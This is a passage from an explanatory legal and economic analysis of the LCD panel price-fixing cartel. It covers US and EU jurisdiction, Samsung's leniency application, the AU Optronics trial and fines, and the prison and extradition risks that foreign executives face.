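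The panels inside finished products affected the size of the fine. The court could fine AU Optronics up to twice what the whole cartel had gained, and the jury counted the gain on both direct sales and imported products. The expert put the average gain at $53 a panel. A gain of that size on 2.6 million panels would total about $138 million and allow a fine of roughly $276 million, but the actual fine was $500 million.

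Motorola's suit against the same cartel reached the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago. In *Motorola Mobility LLC v. AU Optronics Corporation*, Posner (2015) divided the panel purchases of Motorola and its subsidiaries into three groups. Motorola received 1% of the panels in the United States and could sue over those. Its foreign subsidiaries, mainly in China and Singapore, bought the rest. They put 42% of the total into phones that Motorola imported and 57% into phones that they sold abroad.

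The court had first ruled against Motorola in March 2014, treating the effect of a component's price on the price of a phone as indirect. That reasoning could have prevented prosecutions as well as private suits. The Justice Department urged the judges to withdraw the opinion, and they did in July. In the final decision, issued in November and amended the following January, Posner assumed that the effect on American phone prices was direct. Motorola still lost, because its subsidiaries had overpaid for the panels abroad and the higher American phone prices had not caused that overpayment.

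Motorola replied that it set the prices its subsidiaries paid and that the whole group was one business. Posner answered that Motorola treated the subsidiaries as separate companies for tax purposes and could not treat them as part of itself to claim damages. *Illinois Brick* (1977) was another obstacle, because it normally allows only a cartel's direct customers to recover damages under federal law. Posner used the example of a $150 phone to show how hard it is to trace losses further down the chain. If the cartel raises the price of its panel from $10 to $12, the phone might sell for $152, and Motorola might lose no customers. Motorola's own expert calculated that the company had raised its American prices by more than its costs had risen.

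One of the two courts upheld convictions over panels in imported products, and the other refused damages. AU Optronics told the Supreme Court that both decisions could not be right. Verrilli and colleagues replied for the government that a private plaintiff must show its own injury, whereas a prosecutor enforces the law on behalf of the public. Posner had similarly noted that his ruling would not stop the government from prosecuting. This explanation is convincing, but the Ninth Circuit did not rule on whether a prosecution must also satisfy the "gives rise to" requirement, because AU Optronics had never argued this in the lower courts.

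The courts disagree about what "direct" means. In the Ninth Circuit, the effect must be an immediate consequence of the cartel's conduct. The Seventh Circuit and the Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York, require only a reasonably proximate causal connection, which is easier to prove. The difference did not matter for LCD panels, though it could for a minor component that passes through several manufacturers. In June 2015 the Supreme Court declined to hear Motorola's case (*Motorola Mobility LLC v. AU Optronics Corp*, 2015) and left the AU Optronics convictions in place.

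Under these rules, a component maker deciding whether to confess faces a large possible fine and smaller damages. Some damages remain because many American states let indirect buyers sue under state law.

### How the European Union draws the line

The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar position through different reasoning. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), producers in Finland, the United States, Canada and elsewhere had coordinated the prices they charged European customers. The Court held that jurisdiction depends on where the firms carried out their agreement, not where they made it. They had sold pulp in Europe at the agreed prices, so the European Commission could fine them even if they had no offices there.

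This implementation test works well when cartel members sell in Europe themselves, but less well when the goods reach Europe through someone else. In *Intel* (2017), the Court accepted a second basis for jurisdiction, close to the American effects test. The Commission can act if it is foreseeable that conduct will have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU, and a probable effect is enough. The case concerned a dominant firm's treatment of a competitor, not a cartel. Intel objected that its arrangements with the computer maker Lenovo covered processors for delivery in China. The Court replied that the Commission could consider Intel's whole strategy, which aimed to keep laptops with a competitor's processor out of every market, including Europe.

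*InnoLux* (2015) concerned the same LCD cartel as the American cases. InnoLux, a Taiwanese producer, had built panels into finished products at its own factories outside Europe, then sold those products to independent European buyers. The Commission counted the value of those panels when it calculated the fine. InnoLux argued that the panels had changed hands outside Europe, and that the cartel had not fixed the prices of the finished products it sold in Europe. The Court sided with the Commission, because otherwise a producer that also assembled finished goods could escape part of its fine. InnoLux paid €288 million. The Commission did not count panels that cartel members had sold to independent manufacturers abroad, even if the finished products later reached Europe.

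Motorola and InnoLux both lost because of how the law treats a corporate group. American law regarded Motorola's subsidiaries as separate companies, so the parent could not claim their losses. InnoLux could not treat a transfer to its own factory as the final sale, because EU competition law regards a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as a single business. A foreign panel maker therefore faces a larger European fine if it builds the laptops itself. Who builds them matters much less in an American prosecution, as long as the effect on American prices is direct.

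### What other governments object to

Japan told the court in *Nippon Paper* that the United States should not prosecute a Japanese company for what it had done in Japan. Canada, Japan and several European countries filed briefs in *Empagran* against letting foreign buyers sue in America. China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan raised similar concerns in the Motorola case. They argued that each country should decide for itself how to regulate its markets and compensate its customers, and that American treble damages would override those decisions. Posner shared this worry, noting that General Motors had 26 foreign subsidiaries and Exxon 122, any of which might have overpaid a foreign supplier.

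The American reply distinguishes prosecutions from private suits. Verrilli and colleagues pointed out that the LCD producers had carried out part of their agreement in the United States and harmed buyers there. They reported that no foreign government had complained to an American official about the LCD prosecutions, despite regular consultations, and that the complaints had been about damages claims over purchases made abroad. Robert Connolly, a lawyer quoted by Posner, adds that the Justice Department considers other countries' views before it brings a case, while a private plaintiff has no reason to.

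The report that nobody complained comes from the side defending the convictions, but the foreign briefs are consistent with it because they mostly object to damages suits. Japan opposed an American prosecution in 1997, so governments seem to have become more tolerant of such prosecutions since then. One likely reason is that many now have their own cartel laws and leniency programmes, and cooperate with the Antitrust Division on the same cases.

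### Judging a foreign firm and making it pay

A court can have jurisdiction over a foreign firm and still be unable to collect a fine from it. Holmes made this distinction in *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911), a criminal case that Selya cites, when he wrote that a state may punish someone who causes harm there from outside "if the State should succeed in getting him within its power." Courts generally refuse to collect another country's criminal fines, so the United States could not simply have asked a Taiwanese judge to make AU Optronics pay. The European Commission has the same problem with a firm that has no assets in the EU.

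US authorities could easily reach AU Optronics because it had a presence near its American customers. It owned a subsidiary in the United States, and the cartel's members had placed offices and staff near Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Apple. Account managers met these customers every month to negotiate prices. This presence helped the company sell panels, but it also meant that the FBI could search premises in Houston and prosecutors could charge a local company. A court can seize a subsidiary's assets, and it can often order American customers to hand over money they owe a foreign supplier.

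A foreign firm could close its American offices, refuse to pay an American fine and sell only to assemblers in Asia. It would still depend on American computer companies, which often negotiated the panel prices even when a factory abroad took delivery. The United States accounted for about a third of the world market for personal computers with LCD screens, and when Dell, Compaq and Hewlett-Packard accepted a price increase, it usually spread to other buyers. For a large panel maker, losing those customers could easily cost more than a fine. A small supplier with no American offices and few American customers would have much less to lose by ignoring the judgment, and so less reason to confess.

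## The LCD panel cartel: Samsung confesses, AU Optronics goes to trial

American prosecutors could bring charges against every producer in the LCD panel cartel. Samsung confessed and paid no fine, LG Display and several others pleaded guilty, and AU Optronics went to trial before a jury and lost. This one cartel therefore gives some idea of how the consequences of confessing, pleading guilty and going to trial compare.

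### The Crystal Meetings

The cartel's six members were Samsung and LG Display of Korea and AU Optronics, Chi Mei, Chunghwa and HannStar of Taiwan. Together they made more than 80% of the world's LCD panels, according to *An Outsider Looks at a Criminal Antitrust Trial* (Shulman, 2013). Newcomers could not easily undercut them, because a modern panel factory cost about $3.2 billion in 2005 and could make only panels. But the producers had built too much capacity, and government lawyers later told the jury that the resulting glut had pushed prices down by 40% (Taipei Times, 2012).

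The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States*, which answered AU Optronics's appeal and draws on the members' own minutes, gives the fullest account of what the cartel did. On 14 September 2001, senior executives of four Taiwanese companies met in a Taipei hotel room. They agreed to hold prices steady in October and try to raise them in November. AU Optronics's representative suggested inviting the Korean companies, and Samsung and LG attended a second meeting a week later.

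The group then met about once a month for four and a half years. Members called these gatherings the Crystal Meetings, after the liquid crystal in the panels, and took turns hosting them. The host asked each company for its target price for each standard panel size and wrote the answers on a whiteboard. One participant told the jury that if four companies wanted to add $5 to the price of a 15-inch panel and two wanted to add $3, the chairman would propose $5, and that became the agreed increase if nobody objected. Vice presidents usually attended. Presidents and chief executives met separately, at first every quarter, to resolve problems that the vice presidents could not.

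At each meeting, members checked whether everyone had charged the last agreed price and criticised those who had not. If a buyer claimed between meetings that another producer had offered a lower price, a member could telephone that producer and ask, a procedure called the "Hot Line". Members watched prices to Dell and Hewlett-Packard most closely, because other buyers tended to follow these two. In November 2004, for example, Dell wanted 17-inch panels for $165. Samsung announced that it would refuse anything below $170 and hoped the others would join it.

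The members knew the risks, so they changed hotels every time and arrived and left separately. In July 2004, an LG sales manager reminded the group of the American memory-chip cases and urged them to put less in writing. When rumours spread in 2005 that Dell and Hewlett-Packard knew about the meetings, the cartel members sent junior employees instead, who met in tea houses and karaoke bars. Later, after reports of investigations into related industries, the members stopped meeting as a group and exchanged information in pairs, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *Heads-up to price fixing conspirators* (2012). These contacts went on until late 2006.

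### Samsung's application

Samsung applied to the European Commission for leniency in the spring of 2006 (*LG Display Co. Ltd and LG Display Taiwan Co. Ltd v Commission*, Court of Justice of the European Union, 2015). The date of its American application is not public, but it was probably before late 2006, when the FBI used information from an unnamed informant to get a warrant and search AU Optronics's offices in Houston. Samsung's application appears to have started the American investigation, according to a law firm's note (*Judge Orders Record Penalties Against AU Optronics In Criminal Antitrust Case*, vLex).

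Samsung does not seem to have explained its decision publicly, but the timing suggests a reason. In November 2005 it had pleaded guilty in the memory-chip case, where Micron escaped a fine by confessing first, and in March 2006 the first Samsung executives agreed to go to prison. Within about three months, Samsung reported the LCD cartel. It had just learned how severely a company could be punished when a rival confessed first, and after its recent guilty plea it could expect little sympathy if prosecutors caught it fixing prices again. The memory-chip case had also given its lawyers good reason to check what its other divisions were doing.

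The memory-chip conviction cannot be the whole explanation, though. LG was not among the companies that pleaded guilty over memory chips, yet it applied to the Commission for full leniency on 17 July 2006, at most a few months after Samsung. Both companies faced the same rumours that customers had found out about the cartel. The Commission dated the cartel's end to February 2006, so neither had much future profit left to protect. LG may also have guessed what Samsung was doing. In the earlier cost calculation, *p* was rising and *G* was falling for both companies, and the memory-chip conviction gave Samsung an additional reason to hurry.

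Samsung's role at the start of the cartel also mattered, because the Antitrust Division refuses leniency to a cartel's leader or originator. Shulman describes Samsung as apparently one of the initiators. But according to the government's brief, the Taiwanese companies met first and AU Optronics proposed inviting the Koreans. The Justice Department wrote the brief and had also granted Samsung leniency, so it had an interest in this account, but it could cite minutes of the first meeting. Samsung's role mattered less in Europe, where the law since 2002 had excluded only firms that coerced others.

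Samsung gained a great deal by confessing. The Antitrust Division charged neither the company nor its employees over LCD panels. The Commission granted Samsung a conditional exemption on 23 November 2006 and refused one to LG. The Commission later credited Samsung with revealing the cartel and helping to prove it. According to a newsletter from the law firm Erdem & Erdem, the Commission carried out no inspections and relied on documents from the companies. South Korea's competition authority fined cartel members a total of 194 billion won, about $180 million, in 2011. Samsung was the only company to escape all sanctions there, according to Yulchon's *Antitrust Team Obtains Full Exemption from Sanctions for Samsung Electronics* (2011), a notice from the law firm that represented Samsung.

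Customers could still sue Samsung. ACPERA, a 2004 law, reduces a leniency applicant's damages only if it cooperates with plaintiffs. In May 2009, about three years after going to the Commission, Samsung still would not confirm in court that it was the leniency applicant in the United States (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2009). Plaintiffs wanted the court to order the applicant to identify itself and cooperate. Samsung and the Justice Department objected, arguing that an applicant could decide when to come forward and that a court should assess its cooperation only once it asked for lower damages. In December 2011, Samsung, Sharp, Hitachi and other producers agreed to pay a combined $538 million to settle one group of claims (Elias, 2012, *Taiwan co. fined $500 million for LCD price fixing*).

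### The companies that pleaded guilty

Only one firm could get full leniency, and Samsung had already claimed it. The other members could plead guilty and cooperate in return for a lower fine, or deny the charges. LG paid $400 million, Chi Mei $220 million, Chunghwa $65 million and HannStar $30 million.

Two Japanese companies also pleaded guilty, but to narrower conspiracies outside the Crystal Meetings. Sharp paid $120 million and Hitachi $31 million for fixing the price of panels sold to particular customers. Both admitted fixing the price of panels sold to Dell between April 2001 and March 2004. By the time of the AU Optronics verdict, seven companies had agreed to pay more than $890 million, and ten executives had pleaded guilty and accepted prison terms of six to fourteen months.

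These pleas also gave prosecutors witnesses. Samsung's confession revealed the cartel, but the government's brief and Shulman describe testimony only from insiders at Chunghwa, LG and AU Optronics's own American subsidiary. As in the memory-chip case, the companies that came forward later seem to have supplied much of the evidence a jury would need.

### The AU Optronics trial

In June 2010, a grand jury charged AU Optronics, its Houston-based subsidiary and nine people with a single count of conspiring to fix prices. Four of the nine were fugitives when the trial opened in San Francisco on 9 January 2012. The five who appeared were AU Optronics executives, including its former president, Hsuan Bin Chen, and its former executive vice president, Hui Hsiung.

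The prosecutors had unusually good evidence. Participants had written reports of the meetings that listed the prices they had agreed on. Brian Lee, who had attended the meetings for Chunghwa, testified about the figures on the whiteboard. Stanley Park of LG explained that raising the price of a panel directly raised the price of a monitor. Managers from Dell and Hewlett-Packard testified as victims.

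Michael Wong, who ran the Dell account for AU Optronics's American subsidiary, connected the meetings in Taiwan with customers in Texas. In November 2004, Hsiung agreed on prices for Dell in a phone call with an LG vice president, then emailed the prices to Wong and told him to delete the message. Hours later, Wong offered Dell those prices. When the FBI arrived in Houston two years later, Wong and a colleague were at a meeting with Hewlett-Packard. Wong told the colleague to start deleting competitors' contact details from his phone and laptop, but soon realised that agents had probably already seized Wong's own computer.

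AU Optronics did not deny attending the meetings. Its lawyers argued that it had gone only to learn what competitors planned to charge so that it could undercut them. They said that whenever its executives seemed to agree on a price, they were bluffing, as in poker. One lawyer summed this up as "meet to compete". The company's economist, Bruce Deal, pointed out that panel prices had fallen steadily, that producers often broke their supposed agreements, and that buyers such as Dell were powerful enough to resist an increase. The company called no employee to deny that it had conspired.

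This defence had some basis in American law, which lets companies exchange information about prices if they do not agree on them. The judge told the jury so. Shulman thought her instruction too generous to AU Optronics, because courts treat exchanges about future prices as much stronger evidence of an agreement than exchanges about past ones. He also argued that a person who outwardly agrees to fix prices has agreed, even if they secretly intend to cheat. Shulman disclosed that he had filed arguments on both points for consumers who were suing the producers, so he was not neutral.

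Falling prices and cheating among the producers were weaker evidence against a cartel than they may have sounded. LCD panels were becoming cheaper to make, so a cartel could raise profits by slowing the fall in prices without stopping it. Cheating is also common in cartels, which is why these producers spent so much time checking on one another. The prosecution's economist, Keith Leffler, had compared the producers' profit margins during the period of the group meetings with their margins afterwards, and estimated that the cartel gained $53 a panel.

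On 13 March 2012, after an eight-week trial, the jury convicted both companies, as well as Chen and Hsiung. It acquitted Lai-Juh Chen, a former director of the desktop display business, and Tsannrong Lee, a former senior manager for notebook panels. Shulman notes that one of the two men had attended Crystal Meetings and the other had known about them. The jurors could not agree on a verdict for Shiu Lung Leung, a former senior manager who had written reports of the meetings for his superiors. Prosecutors tried him again, with a Chunghwa vice president among the witnesses, and a second jury convicted him that December after three weeks.

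Shulman took the acquittals and the hung jury as proof that "meet to compete" could have succeeded. But the jury may have been reluctant to punish subordinates for a policy their president and vice president had set.

### A fine of twice the gain

The Sherman Act caps a company's fine at $100 million. Another federal law allows a higher fine, up to twice the offenders' gain or twice the victims' loss. Under a Supreme Court ruling from 2000, prosecutors must prove to a jury, beyond a reasonable doubt, any fact that raises the maximum sentence. The AU Optronics case was the first antitrust trial since that ruling in which prosecutors used the law allowing higher fines, according to Reinhart's *AU Optronics Fined $500 Million in Closely Watched Criminal Price-Fixing Trial*.

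Leffler compared profit margins and estimated the overcharge on panels that reached the United States at well above $500 million. A statistical model produced an estimate above $2 billion. The jury found that the cartel's members had gained at least $500 million, which allowed a fine of up to $1 billion.

Prosecutors asked for the whole amount, which was near the bottom of the range in the federal sentencing guidelines. The guidelines start with 20% of a company's affected sales. Prosecutors counted $2.34 billion of price-fixed AU Optronics panels bound for the United States, which gives $468 million. For the most culpable companies, that figure is multiplied by between 2 and 4, so the range was $936 million to about $1.87 billion.

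Prosecutors asked for prison terms of ten years each for Chen and Hsiung, the maximum for price-fixing, and fines of $1 million. They called the LCD cartel the most serious price-fixing cartel the United States had ever prosecuted and argued that lighter sentences would not deter others. They also stressed that the defendants, unlike the companies that had pleaded guilty, had accepted no responsibility.

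On 20 September 2012, Judge Susan Illston fined AU Optronics $500 million, matching Roche's record fine in the vitamins case, and sentenced each executive to three years in prison and a $200,000 fine. She considered the evidence overwhelming and said the men had known their conduct was illegal. But she thought they had acted mostly to help an industry in trouble, with little personal motive.

Illston noted that AU Optronics had already paid to settle one lawsuit and faced others. Reinhart adds that $1 billion would have exceeded the fines of all the other companies combined. The company's lawyer said it had only $80 million in cash, and having to pay the fine at once could lead lenders to demand repayment of $6.5 billion. Illston let it pay in instalments, over one year according to Elias and three according to King & Wood Mallesons. She also put the company on probation for three years,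 with an independent monitor to oversee its compliance programme, and ordered it to publicise its conviction in trade publications in the United States and Taiwan.

AU Optronics appealed against both its conviction and its fine. It argued that "gain" meant only its own gain. Its panels made up about a tenth of the price-fixed panels that reached the United States, so on the jury's minimum figure its own gain might have been $50 million. Twice that is $100 million, no more than the ordinary maximum. The company also argued that the cartel's members should share a single maximum fine. The four members that pleaded guilty had already agreed to pay $715 million, which would have left at most $285 million for AU Optronics.

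The Ninth Circuit upheld the fine in July 2014, in the same ruling that rejected the company's arguments about foreign commerce. Courthouse News reported that the judges found the law's wording unambiguous, since it refers to the gain from the offence and the offence was the whole conspiracy. A small member of a large cartel can therefore face a maximum fine far above what it earned from price-fixing. This increases *F* in the cost calculation, especially for small firms, and strengthens their reason to confess first.

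### The European fines

The Commission calculated its fines from sales, so it didn't have to estimate what the cartel had gained. The EU General Court's *InnoLux v Commission* (2014) sets out the arithmetic for Chi Mei, which had become part of InnoLux. Chi Mei's relevant European sales averaged €359 million a year. The Commission took 16% of that, about €57.5 million, and multiplied it by the four and a quarter years the cartel had lasted. It then added another 16% of a year's sales as a deterrent, and rounded the total down from about €302 million to €300 million.

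The six producers' fines came to almost €649 million, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines six LCD panel producers €648 million for price fixing cartel* (2010). Samsung paid none of it. AU Optronics got a 20% reduction for cooperating, even though it was fighting the American charges. The Commission couldn't imprison anyone, so the company's executives had less to lose by helping.

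LG got a 50% reduction in its fine and paid nothing for 2006, because it was the first to provide evidence that the cartel had continued into that year. It wanted the same treatment for 2005, but Samsung had already supplied evidence for that year, and the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected LG's claim (*The Court confirms the fine of €210 million imposed on LG Display*, 2015). The General Court had already slightly reduced the fines on LG and InnoLux.

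### What the comparison can show

| Company | Choice in the United States | US fine | EU fine, December 2010 | EU reduction for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Confessed first | None | None | 100% |
| LG Display | Pleaded guilty | $400 million | €215 million, later €210 million | 50%, and no fine for 2006 |
| Chi Mei (InnoLux) | Pleaded guilty | $220 million | €300 million, later €288 million | None |
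| Chunghwa | Pleaded guilty | $65 million | €9 million | 5% |
| HannStar | Pleaded guilty | $30 million | €8.1 million | None |
| Sharp | Pleaded guilty to narrower conspiracies | $120 million | Not part of the case | – |
| AU Optronics | Went to trial | $500 million | €116.8 million | 20% |

AU Optronics was fined at least $100 million more than the other companies in the table, but going to trial may not explain the whole difference, because the companies sold different quantities of panels and a larger seller would have paid a larger fine anyway. The European fines allow a rough adjustment for size, since the Commission applied the same percentage of sales to every member. Without the reductions for cooperation, LG would have paid about €430 million, Chi Mei €300 million and AU Optronics €146 million. By this measure AU Optronics was the smallest of the three, yet it received the largest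 American fine, which suggests that going to trial was expensive. The measure is imperfect, because the European figures include panels that a producer built into its own televisions and monitors, and a company's share of sales in Europe may have differed from its share in America.

The American fines also rest on different evidence. Reinhart explains that prosecutors had more sales data by the time of the trial than when they negotiated the earlier pleas, so they attributed more sales to AU Optronics than they would have if it had settled. But AU Optronics' fine was nearly 50% below the bottom of the guideline range, a discount that normally goes only to companies that plead guilty and cooperate.

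The companies also differed in their guilt. AU Optronics had proposed bringing in the Koreans, and its two most senior executives had attended the top-level meetings. Those executives had more to fear from a guilty plea than shareholders did, and Chen was still vice-chairman when he was sentenced. It isn't clear who decided to go to trial, but a company whose leaders risk prison may reject a settlement that would cost its shareholders less. The trial turned out well for the two employees whom the jury acquitted, whereas executives at other companies who pleaded guilty served at least six months in prison.

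Most of these companies also had little choice. LG asked the Commission for the same leniency as Samsung but could not get it because Samsung had applied first. Samsung, which Yulchon describes as the global market leader, thus escaped fines in the United States, Europe and South Korea. HannStar and Chunghwa could reasonably complain that a much larger competitor had profited from the same meetings and paid no fine. Prosecutors accept that unfairness because Samsung might otherwise have kept quiet, and nobody knows how long the cartel would then have lasted.

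## Prison, extradition and travel risk for foreign executives

AU Optronics could pay its fine in instalments, at its shareholders' expense, but two of its leaders faced three years in prison that nobody else could serve for them. American prosecutors have long argued that prison is therefore a stronger threat than any fine. In *Charting New Waters in International Cartel Prosecutions*, Hammond (2006) recalled that many defendants had offered to pay more to avoid jail, but none had offered to serve more time to pay less. He quoted an executive who said that a company could take care of him if only money was at stake, but that once prosecutors talked about his liberty, "there is nothing that the company can do for me."

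### Why a manager may press for a confession or hide the cartel

Suppose a sales director thinks the authorities have a 30% chance of catching the cartel, and expects two years in prison if they do. Staying silent then means an expected prison term of about seven months. If the company confesses and its leniency covers the director, that falls to zero, so the director has a good reason to talk to the company's lawyers. If leniency doesn't cover the director, a confession makes prison much more likely, so the director will want the lawyers to find nothing.

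American policy protects employees automatically only if their company applies for leniency before an investigation begins. The Antitrust Division also checks that employees are cooperating. According to Powers, prosecutors now expect to interview key employees directly instead of accepting a lawyer's summary of what they know. If prosecutors doubt that an employee will cooperate, they can exclude that person from the company's conditional leniency, and the person must then negotiate separately.

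Murray and Tween (2014) warned in *10 Ways to Preserve the Lustre of Leniency* that an employee without protection may conceal the cartel. One of their examples was Australia, where the competition authority could offer a company immunity from civil penalties, but a separate prosecutor decided whether to grant criminal immunity to the company and its staff. An employee who is protected in one country may also refuse to help because they could be prosecuted in another.

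The threat of prison can influence a company even if none of its leaders took part in the cartel, since an employee who fears prosecution may confess to the Antitrust Division before the company does. Hammond (2004), in *Cornerstones of an Effective Leniency Program*, acknowledged that individuals applied for leniency less often than companies, but thought the main value of leniency for individuals was that it made companies apply. This is plausible but hard to verify, since companies seldom explain publicly why they confessed.

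### Carve-outs

A company that misses out on leniency can still protect most of its employees by pleading guilty and cooperating. Its plea agreement normally includes a promise not to prosecute them, but excludes certain people (these exclusions are called carve-outs). The excluded employees need their own lawyers and have to make their own deals.

In the mid-1990s, the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division usually excluded one person per company from the protection of the company's plea agreement, and typically offered that person a deal without prison. It offered these deals because it needed witnesses and documents from abroad and had little power to compel foreigners to supply them. In May 1999 it excluded four people at Roche and four at BASF in the vitamins case, and it later stopped agreeing to sentences without prison.

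Companies that cooperated later tended to have more people carved out. In a rubber-chemicals cartel, Crompton began cooperating within days of the first subpoenas and had three employees carved out, while Bayer, the next to plead guilty, had five. In the memory-chip case, the number rose from four at Infineon to five at Hynix and seven at Samsung. Hammond presented these increases as a consequence of delay. Delay may explain them, but Samsung was also the largest memory-chip producer and may have had more employees involved.

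The Division used to carve out people it considered guilty, people who refused to cooperate and people it was still investigating. Since April 2013, it has carved out only potential targets it has reason to believe took part in a crime, and it files under seal the names of those it has not charged.

Carve-outs give managers a reason to want their company to confess early, while leniency can still protect them. Once another company has obtained leniency, the most senior participants may oppose a guilty plea that would leave them open to prosecution.

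### How often executives go to prison

In June 2004, Congress raised the maximum prison term for price-fixing from three years to ten. In November 2005, the top term for price-fixing under the federal sentencing guidelines rose from 33 months to nine years. Actual sentences have remained far below these limits. According to *Plea Negotiations and Sentencing*, a legal reference text, the average sentence from 2010 to 2015 was 24 months, and the longest on an antitrust charge up to that point was five years.

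The figures below come from Hammond's *The Evolution of Criminal Antitrust Enforcement Over the Last Two Decades* (2010) and, for 2015 onward, the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics*. They cover Americans and foreigners together.

| Fiscal year | Share of sentenced individuals who went to prison | Average prison term |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s average | 37% | 8 months |
| 2000 | 38% | 10 months |
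| 2005 | 67% | 24 months |
| 2007 | 87% | 31 months |
| 2009 | 80% | 24 months |
| 2015 | 80% | 13 months |
| 2019 | 88% | 6 months |
| 2021 | 0% | – |
| 2023 | 66% | 15 months |
| 2024 | 36% | 5 months |

Courts send few people to prison (only five in 2024), so a few cases can change the averages a great deal.

The increase for foreigners was steeper at first. Until 1999, no foreign national had served time in an American prison for taking part in an international cartel. Twenty had done so by March 2006, and more than 40 had served or begun sentences by February 2010. Their prison terms also grew longer, from a few months in the vitamins case to 14 months for a Korean memory-chip executive in 2007 and three years for the AU Optronics executives in 2012.

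In fiscal year 2025, courts imposed 13 prison sentences in the Antitrust Division's cases, according to the Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission*. Sidley's *New U.S. DOJ Antitrust Leadership Signals More Criminal Prosecutions* (2026) reports that the Division's Daniel Glad emphasised a rise of more than 1,200% in total prison days. The 2024 total was about 750 days, so this implies roughly 10,000 days in 2025, or an average of about two years per person. The 2025 total would still be only about a third of the 2007 total.

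Foreign executives may have little to do with this recovery. The budget document lists eleven investigations that recently produced convictions, in markets such as asphalt paving in Michigan, roofing in Florida and school sports equipment. None appears to involve a worldwide cartel. Morrison Foerster (2020) described the Division as relatively quiet on international cases for the previous two years. A foreign sales director who looked only at the number of prison days could therefore overestimate the personal risk.

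### Reaching people who stay abroad

An executive who never enters the United States is difficult to arrest, so the Division tries to make staying away a burden. It puts foreign suspects and witnesses on border watches, which alert officials when one of them arrives in the country. Investigators can then interview the person or serve them with a subpoena. The person risks further charges for lying in the interview, or prosecution for contempt if they leave and ignore the subpoena. If they are already a fugitive, prosecutors will probably ask a court to keep them in custody until the trial is over.

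Since 2001, the Division has also asked Interpol to issue red notices for indicted fugitives. Many Interpol member countries will arrest a person named in a red notice while they consider extradition, so a fugitive who is safe at home risks arrest when travelling abroad. Hammond cited a 2002 Indian newspaper report about the arrest of a Japanese antitrust fugitive in Delhi.

A conviction could normally keep a foreigner out of the United States, but under a 1996 arrangement with the immigration authorities, the Division's prosecutors can promise that it won't if the person pleads guilty and keeps cooperating. Four Korean executives received this promise in their memory-chip plea agreements. They could serve five to eight months in prison and then visit American customers again, whereas a colleague who stayed in Korea might not be able to travel safely for years.

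This choice seems to have brought far more people to American prisons than extradition has. More than 40 foreigners had received prison terms by early 2010, four years before any country extradited someone to the United States on an antitrust charge alone. Most of them must have come voluntarily or already been within reach of American authorities. Hammond said the burden of being unable to travel had helped persuade many defendants to plead guilty.

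### What the extradition cases decided

Most extradition treaties require dual criminality, meaning the act must be a crime in both countries. The 2003 treaty between the United States and Britain, for instance, covers conduct punishable in both countries by at least a year in prison. The dual criminality requirement protects executives in countries that punish price-fixing only with company fines.

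The case of Ian Norris, the British former chief executive of the engineering company Morgan Crucible, tested the rule that extradition requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. American prosecutors accused him of fixing prices between 1989 and 2000, but Britain did not make cartels a specific crime until 2003. In 2005, a London magistrates' court still approved his extradition, reasoning that a dishonest cartel could amount to conspiracy to defraud, a much older offence. Hammond thought prosecutors could use this argument in other countries without criminal cartel laws.

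The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the argument in 2008 because secret price-fixing had not been a crime in itself at the time. Norris was still extradited to the United States. In Principle's *American prosecutors nab alleged antitrust violator in Europe* explains that the basis was obstruction of justice, through the alleged destruction of evidence about the cartel. Obstruction is a crime in most countries, so an executive who destroys documents may become extraditable for doing so even if the cartel itself is not an extraditable offence.

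Romano Pisciotti was the first person extradited on an antitrust charge alone. He was an Italian who had worked for Parker ITR, which made marine hose for carrying oil between tankers and storage facilities. A grand jury indicted him in August 2010, but the indictment stayed secret for three years. German police arrested him on a business trip in June 2013. He arrived in Florida in April 2014, pleaded guilty and received a two-year sentence, according to the Department of Justice.

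Crowell & Moring's *Antitrust Division Announces First Extradition on Antitrust Charge* noted that American officials did not say how Pisciotti's case met the treaty's requirements. But the charge included bid-rigging, which is a crime in Germany. German law treats most other price-fixing as an administrative offence, so the case does not show that Germany would extradite someone only for agreeing on a list price.

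Maria Ullings, a Dutch national, had run cargo sales and marketing at the airline Martinair. A grand jury indicted her in September 2010 for helping to fix surcharges on air freight. She remained a fugitive for almost ten years, until Italian authorities arrested her while she was visiting Sicily in July 2019. She fought extradition, but the appeal court in Palermo ruled against her and she dropped her remaining appeal. The Department of Justice's *Extradited Former Air Cargo Executive Pleads Guilty* (2020) reports that she received 14 months in prison, less the time she had spent in Italian custody, and a $20,000 fine.

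The conduct Ullings admitted involved no alleged bid-rigging, unlike Pisciotti's, so her case is stronger evidence that price-fixing alone can lead to extradition. Her case is still unusual. Seven countries had extradited defendants to the Division in the years leading up to early 2020, but Powers counted only Italy and Germany as having done so solely on an antitrust charge.

Dual criminality has become a weaker defence as more countries have made cartels a crime. Australia did so in 2009. In 2008, a British court imposed the first prison sentences under Britain's cartel law, on three executives in the marine hose case. A country that has made cartels a crime may still refuse an American extradition request.

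### The safety of staying at home

An executive's risk of extradition can depend more on nationality than on the offence. France, Germany and Switzerland generally do not extradite their own citizens to the United States. Pisciotti, an Italian arrested in Germany, could not rely on the constitutional protection that German citizens have, and he later sued Germany over this difference. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany could limit this protection to its own citizens, as long as it first gave Italy the chance to ask for his surrender.

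Executives can therefore avoid an American trial for a long time by staying in a country that won't extradite them. Four of the nine people charged alongside AU Optronics were still fugitives when its trial opened. By January 2020, nearly 14 years after the period of the conspiracy that Ullings admitted, prosecutors had charged 21 executives in the air cargo investigation, but courts had sentenced only eight to prison. Some of the other 13 may have avoided prison for reasons other than staying abroad.

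The value of this safety depends on the person. Someone close to retirement, with family and savings in one country, may find it easy to stop travelling, but a younger sales director who needs to visit customers abroad has more to lose. Sealed indictments add to the uncertainty, because executives may not know at which borders they could be arrested. Fillion, Crofts and Panichi reported in *US prosecutions on criminal antitrust offenses come at a high cost* (2020) that the experiences of three foreigners in American prisons had become a warning to executives elsewhere. Such stories may frighten people more than the small number of extraditions would justify.

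### Whether prison is what makes firms confess

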